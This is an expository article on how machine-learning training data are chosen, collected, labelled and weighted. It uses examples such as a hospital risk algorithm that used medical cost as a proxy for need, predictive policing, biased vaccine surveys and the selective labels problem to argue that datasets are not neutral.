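# How training data are collected and labelled, and why they are not neutral

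## What a training dataset is, and what calling it neutral could mean

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task. To build software that recognises spam, or a tumour on a scan, programmers now usually gather examples with their answers rather than write the rules by hand. An algorithm then searches for a formula that reproduces those answers. People decide which examples to include and which answers are possible, and they often supply the answers too. Researchers have long argued over whether a training dataset can be neutral, partly because they mean different things by the word.

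### How a model learns from examples

Ciston's *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* describes a dataset as a table. For a filter that sorts web forum posts into hateful and not hateful, each row is an instance (one post) and each column is a feature, an attribute of the post in numerical form. A further column holds the label, the answer the model must learn to reproduce. The two possible answers are the classes, and the category the model has to predict is its target. The people who attach the labels are called labellers. The labels developers treat as correct when they train or score a model are the ground truth.

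The model is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable values. At the start, its answers are little better than chance. The training algorithm feeds in a post, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the values slightly to bring the two closer. It does this for every training post, usually many times. Developers hold back part of the dataset and, after training, count how often the model's answers on those unseen posts match the labels. The algorithm never checks whether a label is right. If the labellers consistently mistook sarcasm for hatred, a model that makes the same mistake gets a better score, because the test posts have the same wrong labels.

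Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody has to label the text, because the model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, which the text already contains. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a better assistant by giving it example answers to imitate. They also ask people which of several answers they prefer and reward the model for the preferred kind, often using a second model, called a reward model, that learns to predict those preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the reward depends on the result.

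Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the highest ranges on its reporting form for both text and images, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion pictures. They come from Common Crawl, a public store of web pages, and from the company's own crawler, licensed and private collections, printed texts, the output of other models, and the chats of users who allow it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also lists over a million hours of video. No staff could read all this, so human judgment enters through the choice of sources, the filters and the later training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a written "constitution". It also describes paid workers, hired through outside platforms, who select the better answers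 and test the model for safety.

Whatever the model, its makers go through roughly these steps, and often go back to an earlier one:

1. They choose the target, and the recorded quantity that will stand for it.
2. They collect the items, and filter out duplicates, private details or harmful material.
3. They fix the classes into which every item must go.
4. They hire labellers, write the instructions and build the screen on which the labellers work.
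5. They collect the labels, often several for each item, measure how far the labellers agree, and combine the answers into one.
6. They look for wrong labels and correct what they find.
7. They document the dataset and, with luck, someone audits it.

Web text for pre-training mostly skips the middle of this list. Those steps return when people judge the chatbot's answers.

### Four senses of "neutral"

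Someone who calls a dataset neutral may mean that it represents a stated population, that its labels are correct by a stated definition, that the labels don't depend on who assigned them, or that it treats contested views even-handedly. Even a dataset of a hundred forum posts can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another.

Suppose the forum's moderators draw 100 posts at random from everything members wrote in June. They define a post as hateful if it insults people for their religion or ethnic origin, and the labellers find 12 such posts. The sample is representative of the forum in June, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either side of 12 per cent, which a larger random sample would narrow. If the moderators had instead drawn the 100 posts from those that members had reported, the hateful share might have been 60 per cent. That figure would overstate the hateful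 share of all June posts even if every label were right, and labelling more reported posts would not correct it.

Next, a lawyer checks the 100 posts against the definition and finds three labels that contradict it. The moderators correct them, so all the labels now fit the definition. A second group of labellers then labels the same posts using the same instructions, and agrees with the first group on only 83. In the other 17, members of a group jokingly use an old insult about their own group. The definition does not settle how to label such posts, so the lawyer had accepted either label. The labels therefore still depend on who assigned them, even though they all fit the definition.

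A more precise definition removes that gap. The moderators rule that joking use within a group does not count, but that mockery of a religion does, as an insult to its believers. Both groups of labellers now agree on all 100 posts. But members who regard mockery of a doctrine as ordinary criticism will object that the labels favour the other side, and believers would make the same objection to the opposite ruling. The moderators could make the dataset more even-handed by storing both answers for each disputed post, but the filter would still have to delete the post or leave it up.

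### The case for letting the data decide

The appeal to data draws on a respectable ideal called "mechanical objectivity", in which the observer holds back and lets the instrument do the recording. Gitelman and Jackson, in *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), follow the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison in tracing this ideal to the middle of the nineteenth century, when photography seemed to remove the artist's hand from the picture. The forum's moderators have good reason to want something similar. Moderators who go by hunches may be harsher at the end of a shift, or towards members they dislike, and their hunches leave little for anyone to check and can't be rerun on old cases. A trained filter puts every post through the same formula, whoever wrote it. Anyone who has the labelled test posts can also count how many harmless posts the filter removes, and check whether it removes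 more of them from one group of members than from another.

These advantages are real, with two qualifications. First, a simple filter is more consistent than a chatbot, since general-purpose systems can give different outputs for identical inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Second, counting errors by group requires someone to define the groups first. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *Datasets Have Worldviews* shows why this matters, using a model that sorts drawn shapes into shaded and unshaded. The model's mistakes stay the same throughout, but which shapes it seems to handle worst changes when the reader sorts them into different categories, or merely changes the instruction for shapes that are not quite circles, triangles or rectangles.

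Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, made the boldest version of this case in *The End of Theory*. Anderson (2008) wrote that with enough data, "the numbers speak for themselves", and scientists can stop looking for models because "Correlation is enough." The examples included Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without determining why one page was better than another, and the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species without knowing what any of them looked like.

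Both examples rely on theory. A link records somebody's decision that a page was worth pointing to, and ranking pages by links assumes that such decisions track quality. Venter's statistical discovery of a new species assumes that a sequence unlike any other in the database belongs to one. Anderson had quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, in support, but Norvig disowned the quotation. In his reply, *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig says Anderson admitted to "going for a reaction". Norvig agrees that very large datasets change how science works, and that a computer can often learn a useful model faster than a person can think one up. But even predicting that a coin that has landed heads 513 times in 1,000 will land heads about half the time in future relies on the theory that the future resembles the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin.

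Data alone never determine a model, for a mathematical reason. Suppose the forum's dataset describes each post by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it names a religion. That allows 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different kinds of post. If the 100 labelled posts are all of different kinds, 924 kinds remain unlabelled, and a rule may put each of them in either class. So 2<sup>924</sup> rules fit the examples perfectly, and for any unlabelled kind exactly half of them give "hateful" and half "not hateful". More labels reduce the number of rules that fit, but they do not settle the kinds that are still unlabelled. The learning algorithm must therefore prefer some rules to others, such as simple ones or ones that treat similar posts alike. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called such a preference a bias, which he defined, in the wording that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis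 for choosing one generalization over another" apart from fit with the examples. Bias in this sense does not mean prejudice, and a learner without it could only reproduce the labels in its examples. Norvig's spelling corrector, for example, learns from data but assumes in advance that small errors are more likely than large ones.

### The case that people make the data

The title of the volume that Gitelman and Jackson introduce comes from the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker, who called "raw data" both an oxymoron and a bad idea. On this view, data are already "cooked" when they are collected, because someone has had to pick them out of a continuous world and decide that they count as data. Even a photograph, which isn't drawn by hand, depends on where the photographer chose to stand and when they chose to press the button. Gitelman and Jackson doubt that anyone would disagree, and they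 add that they don't think objectivity is bad or a myth. The slogan is milder than its reputation, since it means that all data involve choices but leaves open how much any given choice matters.

In *Position*, a paper for the conference ICML, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that the choices matter a good deal in machine learning. They hold that people construct every ground truth, whether from instruments, experts, paid crowds or simulations, and that each could have turned out differently. Their best cases come from measurement, where one would least expect them. Investigators who trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74 per cent accuracy; when they assigned the same pixels to 5 broader types and trained again, they reached 92 per cent. Part of that gain arises because confusing two merged types no longer counts as an error. Which version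 is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions. In a catalogue of fresh Martian craters, a crater counted as fresh if it was missing from one image and present in a later one, so a new crater with no earlier picture probably counted as not fresh. The makers of a much-used mushroom dataset put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is sensible for cooking, but they kept no record of which species these were, so later users cannot separate them from the species known to be poisonous.

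Högberg and colleagues answer four objections, with uneven success. To the claim that a good dataset simply represents natural facts, they reply that anyone who retraces the steps will find points at which another choice would have led to another ground truth. The Martian cases support this reply. But they also call the process "contingent, and therefore subjective", and subjectivity does not follow from contingency, because a label can depend on a choice of definition and still be correct under that definition. A crater that is absent from one image and present in the next formed in between, no matter who looks, and each of the doubtful mushrooms either was or was not poisonous.

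Their reply is much stronger where the objector assumes that experts are always right or merely record what they see. Measurements show that doctors disagree with one another about the same case, and that the same doctor gives different answers on different occasions. Crowds vary at least as visibly, so they aren't objective instruments either. But disagreement doesn't always mean there is no right answer. When two radiologists disagree about whether a growth is malignant, at least one of them is wrong. The same may not be true of two readers who disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Researchers discovered that experts are inconsistent by recording their judgments and counting, which is just what the defenders of data recommend.

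Högberg and colleagues concede that models might improve, but they state without argument that no solution can eliminate the contingency. The forum example partly explains why more data would not eliminate it, since a million posts under the moderators' ruling on religious mockery would only repeat that ruling. Google PAIR gives the general reason, which also applies to adding more kinds of data. Any description of the world has to leave something out, however long it gets. Wider collection can, however, fix faults in how the data were sampled. Högberg and colleagues cite work on the image collection ImageNet in which sampling the pictures differently changed the models' accuracy considerably.

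The remaining objection is that acknowledging and documenting all this is too much work. Högberg and colleagues answer that reliable ground truths require it, which a sceptic would dispute. Elsewhere they admit that building several ground truths for one problem, as they recommend, requires money and computing time. They suggest weighing this against the harm of trusting a model too much, but estimate neither. The closest they come to a figure is in a case from medical imaging. The makers of some public MRI datasets had processed the scans in ways they did not document, which made the task artificially easy, and the model's performance fell by 47 per cent when researchers tried it on newly collected scans.

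## Choosing what the model should predict

A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has records of their bills, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no direct measure of sickness. Someone must pick one of these, or some combination, as the model's target. A recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one is called a proxy, and a model with a proxy as its target learns to predict the proxy rather than the unrecorded quantity.

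Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient fares with the programme and without it, and nobody can observe both. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual workaround. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and developers then use next year's medical costs to measure need. The model is therefore trained to predict cost as a substitute for need, which is itself a substitute for benefit.

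### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as democracy or social class. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided this work into four levels. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels to machine learning. Its main example is measuring how far a chatbot's answers demean social groups.

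The researchers start from the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. They narrow it to an explicit definition by choosing some groups (say, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and listing patterns a reader can point to, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They also specify how the patterns combine into a score, which here is the number of times they occur in an answer. Next, they design the instrument, the working procedure that sets who reads the answers, what instructions the readers get and how their counts are added up. They apply the instrument to a sample of answers to produce the scores. Then they question the scores and everything that led to them, and often go back to revise the definition.

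Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people who can't read code help debate the definition. Members of the chosen groups might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which a programmer looking for bugs would not notice. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers but had only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats all labelling as measurement in this sense.

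Even when a camera records the data, someone must define what counts as an example. The Martian crater catalogue that Högberg and colleagues discuss is *New craters on Mars* (2022), by Daubar, Dundas and colleagues. It requires an earlier image of each site, from before the impact. This suits a study of how often meteorites hit Mars, because such a study needs to know when each crater formed. It works much less well for a model that must recognise fresh craters from a single image, because two craters that look identical can end up in different classes. Searchers also look through new images for marks like those around earlier finds, so they are more likely to miss an impact that left an unusual mark. Daubar and colleagues call their catalogue complete at the time of writing but acknowledge observational biases.

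### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses two tests from the social sciences to judge a set of scores. The tests are whether the measurement can be repeated (reliability) and whether it is right (validity). A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching is likely to change that much in a year, so the scores look unreliable. The software behind Britain's Universal Credit benefit had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window starting when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, although a window starting a day later would have included only one payment.

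Averaging repeated measurements can fix unreliability if the errors are random. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's height many times. Each reading is *h* + *e*, where *h* is the true height and *e* is an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Over many readings, the errors cancel and the average approaches *h*. If the patient keeps their shoes on, every reading also includes the heel height, *b*, and the average approaches *h* + *b* however many readings the nurse takes. Jacobs and Wallach give the real example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, and men overstate it by more. A million profiles would give a very precise average for each sex, but both averages would be too high, and so would the difference between them.

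Validity is harder to establish, and it comes in degrees. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. A hospital could turn these kinds of evidence into questions about medical cost.

| Kind of validity | Question about cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does cost reflect the whole of a patient's need, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures of need that have already passed such tests? |
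| Discriminant | Does it also track something it should not, such as how easily a patient can reach a doctor? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it, such as test results? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what researchers already know, for instance that poorer people tend to be in worse health? |
| Consequential | What happens to patients when the hospital acts on the scores? |

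Developers often check a model only by comparing its answers with labels they held back from training. Wallach and colleagues consider this a very narrow idea of validity. When the target is cost, for example, the held-back labels are costs too, so the check can't show whether cost was the right thing to predict. They acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence of validity is enough, except that higher stakes call for more.

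### Medical costs as a proxy for need

By industry estimates, risk-prediction tools of the kind Obermeyer and colleagues studied cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and test results. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. Its makers deliberately left race out. The hospital automatically put forward every patient who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

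Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

However, the algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for the two groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. A Black patient who costs as much as a White patient is therefore usually sicker, so even a perfect forecast of cost would rank Black patients too low on need. More billing records would have made the forecast more accurate without correcting this problem.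 Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues look for the cause in other barriers, such as transport, jobs and child care, and in how doctors and Black patients deal with one another.

A simple count of who was selected would have missed the problem, because Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile but only about 12 per cent of the sample. The problem appears when one compares how ill the patients were.

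To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. In the remaining third, they examined the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

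| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while the group's share of all spending fell by 4.4 percentage points.

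The same paper reports a much larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but it comes from a simulation, not a new target. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the original ranking and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the forecast year, which a working model would have to predict, so the retrained models are the better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

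Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those with the most predicted illnesses at each score. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, and the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

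The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness. A condition is recorded only when someone diagnoses it, so people who struggle to see a doctor look healthier in the records than they are. If Black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, as the difference in spending suggests, the true gap in illness was wider than the measured gap.

### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Police records raise the same difficulty, and there is less to check them against. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, scores defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. As Jacobs and Wallach note, its documentation equates reoffending with a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests as crimes and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

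Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug crime for their test because health surveys provide an estimate that doesn't come from the police. They built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a national survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city took illegal drugs. The estimated rate varied little across the city. Yet two areas, where most residents were poor and non-White, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

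They then ran the city's records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Every day it forecast the crime rate in each square of a grid laid over the city, and flagged the squares with the highest forecasts for extra patrols. Over 2011, these patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

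Patrols can also change the records. Two districts might have the same amount of drug use, while officers record 12 offences a week in one and 10 in the other. If the software sends extra patrols to the first district and they record 20 per cent more offences there, the next week's figures are 14.4 and 10. The gap has more than doubled, though drug use has stayed the same. Lum and Isaac simulated this for Oakland, adding 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the new totals back into it. The forecasts for the flagged squares rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

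Critics replied that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests, that people don't always take drugs where they live, and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime at all. Lum answered for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest, and the magazine article had simplified the description. The answer about where people take drugs is weaker, because HRDAG cites research that most drug use happens indoors, but indoors includes parties and nightclubs. Still, people would have to travel a great deal to produce a 200-fold difference.

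MacDonald, speaking for PredPol in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, explained that the company left out drug crimes because police can enforce the law selectively in different neighbourhoods. Both sides therefore distrust drug records. They still disagree about crimes that victims report, such as car theft, and Oakland's drug figures can't settle that dispute. Lum and Isaac themselves say that residents' readiness to call the police may be a major source of distortion, and that nobody knows how its effect compares with that of patrols.

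HRDAG is right that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, but it does depend on patrols finding more crime wherever they go. The 20 per cent figure for this increase is an assumption. Burglaries that victims phone in are recorded whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the loop should be weaker for burglary than for drug possession.

### Why developers use proxies, and how to test one

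Developers have good reasons to use proxies. Insurers already have the cost of every insured patient's care, whereas a panel of doctors would need a lot of time and money to grade the needs of 50,000 people. Cost was also a reasonable choice. The programmes aim partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes don't lower costs overall. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would have better matched the aim of preventing these crises, and the same insurance claims contain it.

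An explicit target can also be audited. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the fault to one column, replace it and leave the rest of the system alone, which nobody can do with a doctor's hunch. They could do this only because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and makers of commercial software rarely show outsiders all three. Lum and Isaac fear that software can even reduce scrutiny. The public could expect a police chief to justify where patrols went, but the same decisions look scientific when they come from a program that few people understand.

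Anyone with access to the records can test a proxy in much the way that the hospital study did:

1. Write down the goal and every substitution between it and the target, such as benefit, need and cost.
2. List the other recorded quantities that could serve as the target, and ask the people affected for suggestions.
3. Train one model on each, with the same people, features and method.
4. Select the same number of people with each model. Compare who they are, and how much of every rival outcome they account for.
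5. Among people with equal scores, compare groups on a measure from outside the list, such as blood tests or a survey.

The outside measure matters because the options being compared may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other models that rely on arrests, and that this would be falsely reassuring. The comparison can also fail because some outcomes are missing. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

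When the rival models select different people, the test shows what depends on the choice of target, but someone still has to make that choice. Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure an agreed concept from disputes about which concept to measure. Disputes of the second kind are about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue them openly instead of leaving them implicit in the mathematics. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies has reason to predict avoidable cost, while one that wants to reach the people with the most illnesses has reason to predict chronic conditions. In the hospital study, Black patients would have made up 21.0 per cent of the selected group if the target were avoidable cost and 26.7 per cent if it were chronic conditions. More years of records would make both figures more precise, but the hospital would still have to decide which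 aim to pursue.

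## Collecting and filtering the data

Once developers have a target, they need examples, and they usually use data that already exist. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) distinguishes designed data, which come from surveys and experiments, from found data, such as web pages, social media posts and government records. Found data usually form a convenience sample, which contains whoever or whatever was easiest to reach. Even a very large convenience sample can over-represent one kind of person. A hospital's records, for example, cover only the people who came to the hospital.

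### Why a very large sample can be wrong

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed the error of a sample average (the sample's average minus the population's) as a product:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

- *f* is the share of the population that the dataset contains.
- σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the whole population, or how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5, when half the population would answer yes.
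- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether that person is in the dataset. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to get in.

The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. If everyone in the dataset gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0, the error equals the covariance between these numbers and the measured quantity, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the expression above. The formula holds however people got into the dataset, as long as the recorded values are true.

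Suppose 250,000 people in a population of 250 million report whether they have been vaccinated, half the population has been, and ρ is 0.005. Then *f* is 0.001, the square root is about 31.6, and the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points. A random sample of about 40 people would typically have an error about as large. The table shows what happens if the dataset grows while ρ stays the same.

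| People in the dataset | Share of population | Actual error (points) | Margin of error by the usual formula (points) | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.1% | 7.9 | ±0.2 | 40 |
| 2.5 million | 1% | 2.5 | ±0.06 | 400 |
| 50 million | 20% | 0.5 | ±0.01 | 10,000 |
| 200 million | 80% | 0.1 | under ±0.01 | 160,000 |

In a small sample, even a correlation of 0.005 reflects a large difference in behaviour. Here, about 116 of every 100,000 vaccinated people answer, against 84 of every 100,000 unvaccinated people, so the sample is 58 per cent vaccinated. Random selection keeps ρ at around 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the population. For 250 million people that is about 0.00006, some eighty times smaller. This is why a small random sample can be enough, however large the population is.

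The usual margin of error reflects only random sampling error, so as a biased dataset grows, the margin shrinks and the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a large American election survey from 2016, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people's stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400 would.

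Very wide coverage does help, though. Meng compares an administrative file covering 80 per cent of a population with a survey that invites 1 per cent of it and gets answers from 60 per cent of those invited. The file gives the better average unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times. An analyst can't work out ρ from the dataset alone, because it contains no one who was left out. That takes an outside benchmark, or at least experience with similar data.

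Meng's formula applies to averages, and a model that makes individual predictions can sometimes learn well from a lopsided sample. Eckman and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often over-sample rare groups because they want a rule that works for every group. A forum's filter may learn to recognise hateful posts faster if half its training posts are hateful. But the model's accuracy is itself an average, of ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones, so the formula applies when developers measure accuracy on held-back items from a convenience sample.

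### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Most survey results can't be checked against the true answer, but those on vaccination could be, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys. A survey run with Facebook drew about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each round, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

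By May 2021 the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14, and the small poll by about 4. The CDC figure fell within the small poll's stated margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's April estimate of national uptake was no better than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

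Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) helped to run the Facebook survey and defended it in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in individual cities, which required many responses. A constant bias does not prevent comparisons from one week to the next. They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as accurately on 27 March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

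The ranking result is good evidence that the survey had some value. The defence of its trends is weaker, because Bradley and colleagues found that the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani add that some respondents may have misreported their own vaccination. Bradley and colleagues' value for ρ includes any such errors, so it does not isolate the effect of who answered.

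A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the CDC figure. Recruitment for the Axios–Ipsos poll was more careful. Its respondents came from a panel that Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses, and Ipsos lent tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

### What weighting can repair

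Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. The weight is usually one divided by the estimated chance that such a person ends up in the sample. Eckman and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers typically make no such correction when their labellers are unrepresentative.

Suppose a hospital sends a questionnaire to 1,000 former patients, half of them over 60, and gets 400 replies from the older half and 100 from the younger. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the older half and 20 per cent of the younger are still unwell, which is 30 per cent overall. If unwell and recovered patients in each age group are equally likely to reply, the raw replies give 36 per cent, because older people are over-represented. Counting each younger reply four times corrects the estimate to 30 per cent.

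Now suppose that, at any age, unwell patients are half as likely to reply as those who have recovered. The hospital could still receive 400 and 100 replies, but only 25 per cent of the older respondents and 11 per cent of the younger would report being unwell. The weighted figure would be 18 per cent, and the hospital could not detect the mistake from the questionnaires.

Statisticians call data "missing at random" when, as in the first case, the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. The phrase is misleading, since age strongly affected who replied. When the chance depends on the missing answer itself, even among people whose records look alike, weights based on those records can't reliably correct for the gap. The same distinction applies to blanks within a record, such as missing blood test results when doctors ordered the test only for patients who looked ill.

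The vaccine surveys had both kinds of gap. The Facebook survey weighted its respondents by age, gender and state, but not by education or race. People with no schooling beyond high school made up 39 per cent of American adults but only 21 per cent of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. Weighting by education could have corrected that part of the error. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still more than ten points too high in late May. The way Ipsos recruited people for its poll with Axios mattered more than the weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March round of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey.

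Weighting also has drawbacks. A few people with very large weights can dominate the result, and when someone's estimated chance of being in the sample is tiny, a small error in that estimate produces a large error in their weight. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely absent from the sample, because there are no answers to weight.

### Outcomes that an earlier decision kept hidden

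A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this kind of gap, in which a past decision determines which cases have a label. More than 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use risk-assessment tools in criminal justice, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

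The gap does most harm when the person deciding knew something that the record leaves out. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants with long criminal records and release only the 20 whose families have come to court and promised to bring them back. If 2 of those 20 fail to return, a model trained on the released defendants will estimate that people with long records have a 10 per cent risk of failing to return. The rate among the other 80 might have been 40 per cent, but the data include neither the families' promises nor any outcomes for those 80. Officials who use the model to decide whom to release will therefore rely on a figure from an unusually safe group.

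Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a simple example in which the model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. When the developers retrain on accepted cases alone, the fit keeps improving as they raise the model's single adjustable value, so they end up at the highest value allowed. The outcomes of the rejected cases might have led to a lower value, but nobody observes them.

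If the records contain everything that influenced the earlier decision, the labels are missing at random, and weighting can help. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weights with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes, which gives a sound estimate if either part is right. But weighting needs a few accepted cases of every type. If a bank has never lent to applicants below a certain income, it has no borrowers whose outcomes can be weighted to represent them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* finds that standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the records. It proposes filling in some of the missing labels from decisions where experts are consistent. This is reasonable where experts agree because they are right, but it also copies any mistake they share.

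When outcomes are missing for some people, outside knowledge can narrow the possibilities. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 British women aged up to about 45. Over ten years, 51 per cent had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3 per cent of those. From these figures alone, the share of all the women with cancer could be anywhere from 1.5 per cent, if no untested woman had it, to 50.5 per cent, if every untested woman did. National statistics suggest about 2 per cent, which implies a rate of roughly 1 per cent among the untested.

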